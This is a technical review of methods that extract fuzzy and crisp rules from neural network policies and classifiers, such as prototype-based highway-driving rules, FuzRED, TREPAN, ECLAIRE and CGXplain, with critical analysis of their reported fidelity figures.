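Soares and colleagues call the samples that have joined a prototype its data cloud. When a new sample joins, the prototype moves to the average of the cloud. If the cloud already holds S samples, the old position should have a weight of S/(S + 1) and the new sample a weight of 1/(S + 1). The printed equation instead gives both a weight of S/(S + 1), so the weights do not add up to one. With nine samples in the cloud, both weights would be 0.9, and a prototype at 0.5 that took in another sample at 0.5 would move to 0.9. This is presumably a misprint, since prototypes that moved this way would soon leave the range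 from 0 to 1.

Because prototypes are averages, they may not match any situation that occurred, although Soares and colleagues describe them as actual data samples. If the car is in the left lane in half of a cloud's samples and in the right lane in the other half, the average puts it in the centre lane.

The radius changes too. Its new square is the average of its old square and the cloud's variance. If the samples in a cloud have a spread of 0.1, the radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.36, then 0.26, then 0.20, and it gets closer to 0.1 with every sample. Which samples become prototypes therefore depends on the order in which they arrive. For example, the third sample in the table would also have become a prototype if the radius of the prototype at 20 m and 7 m/s had already shrunk to 0.20.

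A starting radius of 0.5 covers much less of the data when there are many inputs, although Soares and colleagues say that the radius does not need tuning for each problem. If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every input, two random samples are typically about 0.5 apart with two inputs, 1.1 with seven and 1.8 with twenty.

At the end of this process, each action has one rule:

IF x is similar to prototype 1 OR x is similar to prototype 2 OR … THEN take this action.

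Similarity follows the same curve as density, but uses the distance from the prototype instead of from the mean. The rule with the highest firing strength determines the output. If OR takes the largest similarity and all the curves have the same width, the rule set is one of Kuncheva's nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Unlike Panda and Kosko's method for digits, the algorithm chooses each action's prototypes without using samples of other actions, so nothing directs it to the boundaries between actions.

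### From prototypes to MegaClouds

The paper's best-scoring model has 4,443 prototypes, 1,315 of them for "maintain". Each prototype has seven inputs, so the model contains about 31,000 numbers, more than twice as many as the network has weights and biases. The numbers are distances and speeds, which a reader can understand, but there are too many for anyone to read, so Soares and colleagues merge the prototypes.

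Each prototype has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other prototype. When two neighbouring cells lead to the same action, the method joins them into one MegaCloud. For example, suppose a single input has "brake" prototypes at 0.1 and 0.2, "maintain" prototypes at 0.5 and 0.7 and another "brake" prototype at 0.9. The cells merge into three MegaClouds: "brake" from 0 to 0.35, "maintain" from 0.35 to 0.8 and "brake" from 0.8 to 1.

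Merging reduced the 4,443 prototypes to 81 MegaClouds, about one for every 55. The 1,315 "Maintain" prototypes became 13 MegaClouds, but the four for changing right while braking did not merge. With seven inputs, cells have many more neighbours than on a flat map, so large groups join up more easily.

Merging cells does not in itself change any decision, since the joined region covers exactly the same points. The decisions change because the method also gives each MegaCloud a new membership function. For a MegaCloud with P prototypes, where sⱼ is the similarity of the input to prototype j, the membership is

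[(s₁⁶ + s₂⁶ + … + s_P⁶) / P]^(1/6).

This is a kind of average that gives most of the weight to the largest values. Suppose a MegaCloud has two prototypes, and an input's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.3. The sixth powers are 0.5314 and 0.0007, their mean is 0.2661, and its sixth root is 0.80. An ordinary average would give 0.60, and the maximum would give 0.90. Soares and colleagues chose the power of 6 because it gave the best agreement in their experiments.

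Dividing by P puts large MegaClouds at a disadvantage. If an input coincides with one prototype in a MegaCloud of 100 and is far from the other 99, its membership in that MegaCloud is only 0.46. A MegaCloud with a single prototype would win with a similarity of 0.5, even though its prototype is further from the input.

The formula still uses every prototype, so it doesn't make the model any smaller. To write shorter rules, Soares and colleagues represent each MegaCloud by the mean of its prototypes:

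IF x is similar to mean 1 OR x is similar to mean 2 OR … THEN take this action.

With seven inputs, the 81 means contain 567 numbers. But rules based on these means can give different decisions from the original prototypes. In the one-input example, the means are at 0.15, 0.6 and 0.9. Choosing the nearest mean moves the boundaries from 0.35 and 0.8 to 0.375 and 0.75, which changes the decision over 7.5% of the range.

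A mean can even fall outside its own MegaCloud. For example, a square chart could have a "maintain" prototype in the middle and eight "brake" prototypes around it, at the corners and halfway along the sides. The eight "brake" cells would merge into a ring, and their mean would lie exactly on the "maintain" prototype, so a reader would see one point representing both actions.

Soares and colleagues do not state which version produced the 97.88% agreement. Since they tuned the power of 6 for agreement, the figure probably comes from the formula that keeps all 4,443 prototypes. In that case, the paper does not report the fidelity of the short rules that people are meant to read.

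### Which inputs go into the rules

The number of inputs strongly affects this method because similarity depends on distance, and every input adds to the distance whether or not the network uses it. Two situations may match in every respect that affects braking, yet seem far apart because the cars behind are in different places. A decision tree can leave such inputs out of its tests.

Soares and colleagues choose the inputs using a ranking from an earlier paper of theirs, *Explainable Density-based Approach for Self-driving Actions Classification* (2019). For each input separately, they calculate the density 1/(1 + z²) of every sample and add up the results. They rank inputs with higher totals as more important, arguing that the samples for different actions overlap less on these inputs.

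This reasoning doesn't hold, because the total depends only on how the input is distributed. The table shows the average density per sample for some common cases.

| How the input varies | Average density |
|---|---|
| Two values, equally common | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread over a range | 0.60 |
| Normal (bell-shaped) distribution | 0.66 |
| Two values, one of them in 99% of samples | 0.98 |

None of these calculations involves the network's output. An input that hardly ever changes ranks near the top, even if the network ignores it.

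An input that separates the actions perfectly can rank last. Suppose an input is always close to 0.2 when the network brakes and close to 0.8 when it maintains speed, and the two actions are equally common. Every sample is then about one standard deviation from the overall mean, so the average density is about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

Soares and colleagues rank the inputs separately for each action, so the ranking depends somewhat on the network's output. But an input's total for one action still does not show whether its values differ for other actions. Suppose the braking network has a third input, outside temperature, which is normally distributed and which the network ignores. Among the samples where the network brakes, temperature has an average density of 0.66, while gap and closing speed have 0.63 each, so temperature ranks first even though it has no effect on braking.

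Their procedure partly remedies this by removing inputs one at a time, starting from the bottom of the ranking, until agreement with the network falls. In the braking example, removing either gap or closing speed would lower agreement immediately, so the procedure would keep both. It would also keep temperature, which ranks higher, because it would stop before testing it.

For the highway network, agreement rose and then fell as inputs were removed:

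| Inputs kept | Overall agreement | Agreement on hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.54% | 49.46% |
| 10 | 97.41% | 91.34% |
| 7 | 98.94% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 96.75% | 78.06% |
| 3 | 94.89% | 39.92% |

The rules missed about half of the network's hard braking with all 20 inputs, and about 6% with seven. Soares and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting, meaning that the rules no longer followed accidental patterns in the training data. Calculating distances from fewer irrelevant inputs would have the same effect. Removing inputs clearly helped, but the paper does not compare this ranking with any other, so the results do not show that it chose the best seven.

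The seven inputs for "maintain" were:

- the relative velocity between the agent and the car in the centre
- the distance to the car ahead in each of the three lanes
- the velocity of the cars ahead on the left and on the right
- the distance to the car behind in the centre.

The paper's printed rule for changing left while braking uses the same seven inputs. It has no condition on the car behind in the left lane, although Nageshrao and colleagues' safety check tests the gap to that car before a move to the left. It also omits the agent's own position across the road, which shows whether there is a lane to the left, but it has two conditions on the car ahead on the right. An engineer who took this rule as a description of the driving system would conclude that the system moves left without checking for a car behind.

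The same group later selected inputs by density, class by class, in an image classifier described in *Detecting and Learning from Unknown*. Lancaster University's *eXplainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* page presents the highway rules as an application of xDNN, another of the group's image classifiers.

### How often the rules agreed with the network

Soares and colleagues held back 20% of the samples for testing and compared their rules with standard learning methods trained on the same data. They call the scores "accuracy", but the labels are the network's own actions, so the scores measure fidelity. The next table gives the number of samples, prototypes and MegaClouds for each action, followed by four models' percentage agreement with the network. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

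| Action | Samples | Prototypes | MegaClouds | Prototype rules (%) | MegaCloud rules (%) | Decision tree (%) | Random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 217,494 | 1,315 | 13 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Accelerate | 12,706 | 1,009 | 14 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| Brake | 6,033 | 482 | 8 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| Hard brake | 4,530 | 360 | 10 | 94.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 98.1 |
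| Change left | 8,078 | 649 | 15 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Change left and brake | 213 | 17 | 6 | 92.7 | 72.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| Change right | 7,704 | 607 | 11 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| Change right and brake | 102 | 4 | 4 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 75.4 |
| All samples | 256,860 | 4,443 | 81 | 98.94 | 97.88 | 97.02 | 98.31 |
| Unweighted mean of the eight actions | | | | 91.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |

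"Maintain" makes up about 85% of the samples, so it dominates the overall scores. The unweighted mean counts every action equally, so a model that always maintained speed would score 12.5%. On this measure, the prototype rules still come first, but the MegaCloud rules drop from just above the decision tree to just below it.

The gap between the MegaCloud rules and the tree is too small to mean much. Only 102 samples show the agent changing lanes to the right while braking, and a fifth of them is about 20. One more correct answer among those 20 would raise that action's score by five points and the unweighted mean by about 0.6, which is more than the gap.

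The merging reduces agreement most for braking. Agreement on ordinary braking falls from 98.5% to 82.9%, and the MegaCloud rules miss nearly one in five of the network's hard brakes. The overall score falls by only about one point because these actions are rare, but they may matter most to someone checking whether a car is safe.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The sample counts for the eight actions add up to 100 fewer than the total of 256,960 that Soares and colleagues give. The average of the per-action scores, weighted by how common each action is, should equal the overall score. It nearly does for both fuzzy models with seven inputs, but with all 20 inputs it is 95.6%, not the reported 94.54%. Soares and colleagues also say that their rules beat the other methods on five of the eight actions, but their figures show this for only four: "maintain", "accelerate", "brake"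 and "change right".

The comparison gave the fuzzy rules an advantage. All the methods used the seven inputs selected by the density ranking, a number Soares and colleagues chose because their own rules scored best with it. A decision tree or random forest might have done better with all 20 inputs. Most of the competing methods also ran with default settings, although the researchers tuned XGBoost and CatBoost. Even so, the random forest came within 0.7 points of the prototype rules overall.

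The way the samples were split into training and test sets may have raised every score. Traffic changes little from one second to the next, so neighbouring samples from the same drive are often nearly identical. If the split was random, many test samples had a near-copy in the training data, which especially helps a method that stores examples. Soares and colleagues do not state whether they kept whole drives together.

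The paper presents the rules as readable and illustrates them with drawings of membership functions and car positions. It did not ask engineers or drivers to use the rules, for example to predict what the network would do next, so it has no direct evidence that the rules help anyone understand the network.

They also did not test the rules in closed loop, which *Interpretable-AI Policies using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees for Discrete Action Systems* (2020) describes as controlling an agent from the first step of a task to its successful end. The network controlled the car in every drive that supplied the highway data, so a wrong answer from the rules never affected the next situation. At one decision per second, 98.94% agreement means the rules would disagree with the network about 38 times in an hour of driving. Some of these disagreements would be harmless, such as accelerating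 a second late. Others could put the car in situations the network never encountered, where the rules have no prototypes nearby.

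## What other fuzzy rule sets have been fitted to networks?

Soares and colleagues chose the inputs for their highway rules using a ranking that depended little on the network's output. Two later methods rank inputs by their effect on the network and then produce rules that use words such as "low" and "high". Another method fits linear rules to an agent with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, whereas the highway rules could only select an action from a list.

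Fitting a fuzzy system to a network can also improve the fuzzy system. In *Distilling a Deep Neural Network into a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Inference System*, Gu and Cheng (2020) used a deep classifier to train a TSK system and found that it generalised better than one trained directly on the data.

### Rules built from attribution scores

An attribution method scores how much each input raised or lowered the network's output for one example. These scores are local explanations. Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, used them to build global rules for networks that classify tabular data. Their algorithm has six steps:

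1. Calculate the attribution scores of every input for every training example.
2. Divide each input's range evenly into overlapping triangular fuzzy sets, such as low, medium and high. All rules share these sets, so "high" has only one meaning for each input.
3. For each example, write one rule from its highest-scoring input, one from its top two and one from its top three. The conditions use the labels that fit the example best, and the THEN part gives the example's class.
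4. Where rules have the same conditions but different classes, keep the most confident one. Delete every rule with a confidence of 0.5 or less.
5. Delete a rule if a shorter one reaches the same class from some of the same conditions with at least as much confidence.
6. Keep only the most confident rules for each class.

A rule's confidence is m / (m + n), where m is the total degree to which it matches examples of its own class and n the total for other classes. Examples of rare classes count for more in both totals. In one illustration, "IF x1 is low AND x5 is high" has a confidence of 0.899. Adding "AND x9 is low" lowers the confidence to 0.765, so step 5 deletes the longer rule. Each rule's weight is twice its confidence minus one, and a new input gets the class of the rule with the highest product of firing strength and weight.

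One of the six test problems had a known answer. Each of its 1,000 examples has ten random inputs between 0 and 1, and the class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1. The algorithm extracted five rules from one network. Three of them describe this pattern correctly in terms of the first two inputs, and the other two have lower confidence. The rules averaged 96.5% accuracy and 93% fidelity over five splits of the data.

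These figures imply that the rules were sometimes right where the network was wrong, as TREPAN's tree was on the DNA task. The two disagreed on 7% of the examples, but the rules were wrong on only 3.5%, so on at least 3.5% the rules were right and the network was wrong. This happens because step 3 takes the class from the true label rather than the network's output. The network contributes only the ranking of inputs, so where it makes a mistake, the rules may describe the data instead.

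Aghaeipoor and colleagues also ran a standard fuzzy rule learner on all the inputs, and it did much worse on this problem and on two breast-cancer data sets. They conclude that the network is needed to find the important inputs. But they did not try a feature-selection method that uses only the labels. Such a method might have found the same inputs.

The rule sets were much smaller. On one breast-cancer task with 1,000 measurements of gene activity, the method produced about 30 rules with two conditions each, which together used about ten of the measurements. On the other breast-cancer task, where some classes are rare, two versions of the method had the highest fidelity while averaging only 2 and 2.5 rules. These rules did not cover all the classes properly, and Aghaeipoor and colleagues call the fidelity figures unreliable. The highway data, where one action dominated, posed the same problem.

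### FuzRED's association rules

*Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also starts from attribution scores. It uses SHAP, which scores each input's contribution to a prediction relative to a baseline. FuzRED combines these scores over many examples, for instance by averaging their absolute values, and typically keeps the top 20 inputs.

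FuzRED then fits two or three bell curves to each input's values. The probability that a value belongs to a curve becomes the value's degree of membership in "low", "medium" or "high". In a spam-detection test, one input was the frequency of the word "george", which ranged up to 33. Values up to 2.2 are fully "low", those from 2.2 to 12.6 are fully "medium" and those above 13.4 are fully "high". The labels overlap only between 12.6 and 13.4, so these fuzzy sets are almost crisp.

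The rules come from association rule mining, a technique that shops use to find products that customers buy together. It searches for conditions that often occur with a particular outcome, and rates each rule with two numbers:

- Support is the degree to which an example matches both the conditions and the outcome, averaged over all examples.
- Confidence is the rule's support divided by the average degree to which examples match the conditions alone.

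FuzRED allows up to three conditions per rule and joins them with AND by taking the smallest membership grade. To shorten the list, it sorts the rules by confidence and then by support. It takes the top rule, removes the examples that rule applies to, and repeats with the next rule until no examples or rules remain.

The team tried FuzRED on a spam classifier with 57 inputs, a phishing-link classifier with 87 inputs and a simulated robot. The table shows a larger and a smaller rule set for each.

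| Task | Minimum confidence | Rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 96 | 92.4% |
| Spam | 0.60 | 67 | 79.7% |
| Phishing | 0.80 | 52 | 97.2% |
| Phishing | 0.95 | 34 | 66.2% |
| Robot | 0.60 | 42 | 99.8% |
| Robot | 1.00 | 22 | 86.1% |

Coverage differs from fidelity because an example counts as covered if at least one rule matches both its inputs and its outcome, even if other rules give the wrong outcome. *Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* reports no overall fidelity. FuzRED also extracts its rules from the same test data it uses to measure coverage, so the coverage figures do not measure how well the rules would work on new inputs.

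Some rules add coverage but little information. The last rule in the 67-rule spam set says that an email is genuine if it has few dollar signs and only short runs of capital letters. The rule's confidence is 61.6%, which together with its support implies that these conditions hold for about 94% of emails. About 61% of all emails in the data set are genuine, so the rule does little better than labelling every email genuine.

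Other rules are more useful. One classifies emails as genuine if they often contain "george". The people who compiled the data worked at Hewlett-Packard and contributed their own emails, and one of them was George Forman. A developer who saw this rule would know that the classifier might not work on anyone else's inbox. Some rules are harder to read. One phishing rule requires a site's page rank to be both low and high, which is possible only where the two fuzzy sets overlap.

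The robot had to visit a red, a blue and a yellow box in that order. An object detector supplied the positions of the boxes, and the rules came from ten successful runs. They show that the robot turns left to look for the red or blue box but right to look for the yellow one. Two rules with 100% confidence conflict:

- IF the target is blue AND the blue box is in view THEN move forward
- IF the target is blue AND the red box is in view THEN turn left

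Both rules apply when the robot can see both boxes, and they don't determine what it would do then. Since neither rule was ever wrong, this situation almost certainly didn't occur in the ten runs.

### Fuzzy rules around one prediction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Local Surrogate Models for Black-Box Model Explanation*, fit fuzzy rules to a model's behaviour around a single input. They follow the usual local procedure but give more weight to points nearer the input. LIME, a widely used local method, does much the same but fits a linear model. According to Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, Zhu and colleagues compared their method only with LIME, on three data sets.

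Tekin ran a broader comparison of global surrogates for models that included neural networks. On 12 classification data sets, fuzzy rules averaged 88.9% fidelity and decision trees 90.0%. The fuzzy rule sets were much larger, averaging 176 rules against 17 leaves (the end points of a tree's branches). Words such as "high" in the fuzzy rules may still be easier to read than a tree's numerical thresholds, but Tekin did not test this with users.

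### Linear rules for a lunar lander

Araballi and colleagues report a large advantage for fuzzy rules over a tree, whereas Tekin found none. Their rules approximate a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The network receives eight inputs: the lander's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its angle, its rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. They recorded 5,000 situations with the network's actions and used 80% of them for fitting.

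K-means clustering groups the situations by repeatedly assigning each sample to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moving each centre to the average of its samples. Each cluster becomes one first-order TSK rule. The cluster's centre and spread define a membership function for each input, and the product of the memberships is the rule's firing strength. The result resembles a set of linear policies, one per Voronoi cell, except that neighbouring rules blend into each other.

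Weighted ridge regression then fits the THEN parts. For each rule and each output, it chooses the coefficients w and the constant b that minimise

Σⱼ f(sⱼ) × (aⱼ − w·sⱼ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where sⱼ is a recorded situation, aⱼ the network's action there and f(sⱼ) the rule's firing strength. Situations that fire the rule strongly therefore count for more. The last term penalises large coefficients, and Araballi and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

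They propose two main measures of how well the rules explain. Rule activation density is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²,

where p is each rule's share of the total firing strength. It equals 1 when only one rule fires and 1/N when all N rules fire equally. A high value means that a reader needs to check few rules. Set coverage is the average over all test situations of

(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_d) / d,

where d is the number of inputs and m, for each input, is the highest membership that any rule gives its value. Araballi and colleagues take a value near 1 to mean that the rules cover the situations the lander meets.

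| Surrogate | Fidelity | Mean squared error | Trajectory distance | Activation density | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rules, triangular | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 1.05 | 0.814 | 0.933 |
| 16 rules, Gaussian | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 0.87 | 0.723 | 0.974 |
| 8 rules, triangular | 95.8% | 0.0012 | – | 0.801 | 0.963 |
| 4 rules, triangular | 97.8% | 0.0007 | – | 0.863 | 0.937 |
| Tree with 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 1.32 | – | – |
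| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 0.55 | – | – |

The fidelity column is hard to interpret because Araballi and colleagues do not define when two continuous actions count as matching. The squared errors correspond to typical errors of 0.073 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.086 for the tree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The tree's error is only 18% larger, although its fidelity is 21 points lower. A looser or stricter tolerance for matching could change the fidelity gap considerably.

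### Fuzzy or just linear?

Araballi and colleagues attribute the rules' advantage over the tree to smooth interpolation between rules, but the rules also have linear THEN parts, whereas each leaf of the tree gives a constant action. Suppose a controller should decelerate at 0.5v for closing speeds v from 0 to 10 m/s. One linear rule reproduces this exactly without any interpolation, while a tree with 16 leaves approximates it in 16 steps. The rules also have far more adjustable parameters. Sixteen rules with eight inputs and two outputs have 256 centres and widths and 288 coefficients and constants, while the tree has 15 thresholds and 32 constant outputs.

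The results for smaller rule sets also point towards linearity. Fidelity rose from 81.5% to 97.8% as the number of rules fell from 16 to 4, and four rules beat the small neural network that Araballi and colleagues treat as the upper limit. They call this "less is more" and suggest that the network being approximated has a few dominant modes of behaviour. A simpler possibility is that its actions are close to a single linear function of the inputs. They do not report results for a single rule, which would be roughly an ordinary linear regression. If it scored near 97%, the clusters and membership functions would be adding almost nothing.

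Tekin's benchmark offers some indirect support, because its fuzzy rules have constant THEN parts. On a model that predicts California house prices, the rules reproduced 42% of the variation in its outputs, while a tree reproduced 84%. Smooth memberships alone did not make the rules better than a tree at imitating a continuous output. Tekin plans to add linear THEN parts.

*Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) had already matched the performance of another lunar-lander agent with four fuzzy rules. It left out the two leg-contact inputs because inputs with only two values produced degenerate fuzzy sets. Even with four rules and six inputs, the paper could not easily summarise the whole policy, although it identified vertical and angular velocity as the most important inputs.

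### Triangular or bell-shaped memberships

A triangular membership function falls to zero at a fixed distance from its centre, here 1.5 times the cluster's spread, while a Gaussian one never reaches zero. So fewer triangular rules fire at once, which explains their higher activation density. Araballi and colleagues recommend triangles for rules that people will review, arguing that they lose no fidelity. Their matching score supports this, but the triangular rules had a 43% larger squared error than the Gaussian ones and followed the network's trajectories less closely.

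Triangles can also leave some inputs with no active rule, which set coverage does not detect. Suppose one braking rule is centred on a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, and another on 40 m and 8 m/s. Their triangles reach zero 15 m and 3 m/s from these centres. For a car 10 m ahead and closing at 8 m/s, the gap fits the first rule perfectly and the speed fits the second perfectly, so set coverage is 1. But neither rule fires, so the weighted average becomes 0/0.

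Such gaps could be common with more inputs. If a cluster's samples followed independent bell curves on the lander's six continuous inputs, only about 42% of them would fire their own cluster's rule. Araballi and colleagues take the high coverage as evidence that the surrogate avoids unsafe extrapolation, but they do not say what it does when no rule fires.

Their worked example of activation density also contains an error. They give the density as 0.89 for two rules that fire at about 0.7 and 0.28, but the formula gives about 0.59. The weaker rule therefore has a real influence on the action.

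To compare trajectories, Araballi and colleagues ran the network and each surrogate from the same ten starting states. They aligned each pair of trajectories with dynamic time warping, which allows one to lag behind the other, and measured the remaining distance. Soares and colleagues did not attempt a closed-loop test like this. The 16 triangular rules came closer to the network than the tree did, but the distances have no natural scale, and Araballi and colleagues do not report how often the surrogates landed safely.

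### What the printed rules leave out

Araballi and colleagues print several of the 16 triangular rules as evidence that people can read and check them. Two concern a lander to the left of its target:

- IF horizontal position is about −0.61 AND height is about 1.98 AND the lander is drifting left (with vertical speed, angle and rotation near zero) THEN main engine = 0.36, side thrusters = 0.71
- IF horizontal position is about −0.76 AND height is about 3.04 AND the lander is moving up THEN main engine = 0.41, side thrusters = −1.74

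They describe both side thrusts as corrections to the right, but the numbers have opposite signs. The value −1.74 is also outside the allowed range of −1 to 1.

The printed THEN parts probably omit the linear terms. The method fits a coefficient for every input, but the printed rules show only one number per output. If that number is the constant b, it is the rule's output when all inputs are zero, which is far from the situation in the IF part. For example, if the missing coefficient were −3 for horizontal position and zero for the other inputs, the side thrust at a horizontal position of −0.76 would be −1.74 + 2.28 = 0.54, which has the same sign as in the other rule.

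The printed rules also have shortened IF parts. One has a single condition, that the lander tilts by about 0.20, although the rule's firing strength depends on all eight inputs. Araballi and colleagues say that experts could check the rules for unsafe actions and that these rules contain none. The printed versions omit the action each rule produces, so readers cannot use them to check this.

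## What do crisp rules and decision trees offer instead?

A reader needs the membership function behind each word to understand a fuzzy rule. Crisp rules don't need these functions, because anyone can check whether a gap is below 25 m. However, each condition in an ordinary crisp rule compares one input with one threshold, so the rule covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes fit a slanted boundary badly.

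### The cost of straight edges

The braking network brakes when v exceeds 0.2d, and the single crisp rule from the first section agreed with it on 75% of inputs. Four evenly spaced rules do better:

- IF d < 10 AND v > 2 THEN brake
- IF d < 20 AND v > 4 THEN brake
- IF d < 30 AND v > 6 THEN brake
- IF d < 40 AND v > 8 THEN brake

One corner of each box touches the network's boundary, so together the boxes form a staircase inside the braking region. With k rules, the staircase misses k + 1 identical triangles along the boundary. If both inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each triangle has an area of 1/(2(k + 1)²). The rules therefore agree with the network on

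1 − 1/(2(k + 1))

of all inputs. That is 75% for one rule, 90% for four, 95% for nine and 99% for 49. Every error is a failure to brake. A box that extends past the boundary can score higher: "d < 33.3 AND v > 3.3" reaches 83% on its own, but it sometimes brakes when the network does not.

The number of steps in the staircase grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a slanted boundary depends on three inputs, the steps have to run in two directions, so halving the error takes about four times as many rules. With n inputs, it takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many. This matters in practice because the decision boundaries of network policies do not run parallel to the axes, as *VESPA* (2026) points out.

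A slanted (or oblique) condition removes the staircase. The single test v − 0.2d > 0 matches the braking network exactly. It is easy to read with two inputs, but a slanted condition on 20 inputs is a weighted sum of 20 terms, much like a unit in the network. M-of-N conditions shorten the description but keep the staircase. For example, "at least five of d < 10, d < 20, d < 30, d < 40, v > 2, v > 4, v > 6 and v > 8" covers exactly the same staircase as the four rules above.

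Fuzzy edges make the output change gradually, but they do not slant the boundary by themselves. The two fuzzy braking rules matched the network because they competed, and their firing strengths were equal along the slanted line. Gradual changes matter most when the output is a quantity such as force. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a crisp tree to a network that balances a pole. The network varied its force smoothly, but the tree could apply only a few fixed levels, and it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other when it controlled the pole in the network's place.

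### TREPAN: a tree grown from queries

TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, uses M-of-N tests to keep its trees small. The first section described how it generates new inputs for the network to label. The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network's classes.
2. Choose the node of the tree where a further split could raise fidelity most.
3. Generate extra inputs that reach this node, and find the single-input test that best separates the classes.
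4. Try to improve this test by adding conditions one at a time to make an M-of-N test.
5. For each new branch, query the network until it is clear whether nearly all inputs there get the same class. If they do, stop splitting that branch.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no branches need splitting or the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 2 scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 50% of the time. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the second node first. In step 5, Craven and Shavlik stopped splitting when they were 95% confident that at least 95% of a branch's inputs got the same class.

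TREPAN's trees were limited to 15 tests. Across four data sets, they averaged 9 to 12 tests, and their fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The difference in size between these trees and those of C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the true labels, was largest in finding protein-coding regions in DNA. C4.5 used 155 tests to reach 90.3% accuracy on that task, while TREPAN reached 91.4% with ten.

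Counting tests understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because each M-of-N test can contain several conditions. On the DNA task, its ten tests contained 36 conditions. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN used fewer tests than C4.5 (11.8 against 17.5) but more conditions (20.8 against 17.5). Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees on people.

Later researchers extended tree extraction to other settings, including control tasks with VIPER. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents another method for extracting rules and trees, reports that the number of rules varied more with TREPAN than with CORTEX.

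### ECLAIRE: rules from the hidden layers

TREPAN uses only the network's inputs and outputs, but a hidden unit may already compute something useful, such as v − 0.2d. A rule about that unit would need only one condition, although explaining the network to a person would then require translating that condition back into the original inputs.

Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, translate one condition at a time, working backwards through the layers. If a rule has three conditions and each one translates into ten alternatives, the result is up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the next layer can multiply them again. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ECLAIRE, which translates all the conditions of a rule together:

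1. Run the network on the training inputs and record every hidden unit's value and the final class.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's class from that layer's values, and turn the tree into rules.
3. For each of these rules, mark which training inputs satisfy its conditions.
4. Fit a second tree that predicts these marks from the original inputs.
5. Turn each path that predicts "satisfied" into a rule for the class that the hidden-layer rule predicted.
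6. Combine the rules from all layers and let them vote. If no rule applies, use a default class.

Because ECLAIRE handles each rule and each layer separately, its running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the size of the network, while the running times of DeepRED and REM-D grow exponentially. The final rules still compare one input at a time with a threshold, so if a hidden unit computes v − 0.2d, step 4 turns its slanted boundary back into a staircase.

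One test used the ten-input task from the previous section, which follows the XOR pattern, where exactly one of two conditions must be true. ECLAIRE reached 91.4% fidelity with an average of 87 rules. REM-D reached 88.2% with about 3,300 rules, and DeepRED reached 88.1% with about 9,100. C5.0, a successor to C4.5, found no rules when trained only on the network's outputs, and its fidelity was 53%. Ordinary tree learners choose one split at a time, and in XOR no single split on either relevant input separates the classes.

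ECLAIRE did worse with many classes. On a task with 26 letters, its fidelity was 55.7%, compared with 60.3% for C5.0 trained on the network's outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that too few examples satisfied each hidden-layer rule for the second tree to learn it well. Adding the original inputs as an extra layer raised fidelity to 64.7% but required more than 1,800 rules.

### CGXplain's three complaints

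Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXPLAIN*, criticised earlier methods of this kind for three reasons. The first was poor alignment, because when inputs are correlated, the rules may give the same answers as the network while using different inputs. The second was complexity, because methods that optimise only for accuracy can produce thousands of rules. The third was instability, because tree learners can produce different rules for the same network on each run.

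Their method, CGXplain, replaces the tree learner with column generation. This technique starts with a few candidate rules and uses linear programming to choose the best combination. The solution also indicates what kind of new rule would improve the result most, so the algorithm adds such a rule and solves again. Penalties on the number of rules and conditions keep the set small. The full procedure is:

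1. Fit rules to the network's outputs by column generation.
2. Mark the inputs where these rules disagree with the network.
3. For each hidden layer, fit rules that predict these disagreements.
4. Translate each new rule directly into conditions on the original inputs.
5. Add it only if it raises fidelity.

The table shows each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets. The figures for C5.0 and ECLAIRE are from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The MAGIC task is to recognise gamma rays in telescope data, and the last two tasks use breast tumour data.

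| Task | C5.0, outputs only | ECLAIRE | CGXplain, outputs only | CGXplain, with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) |
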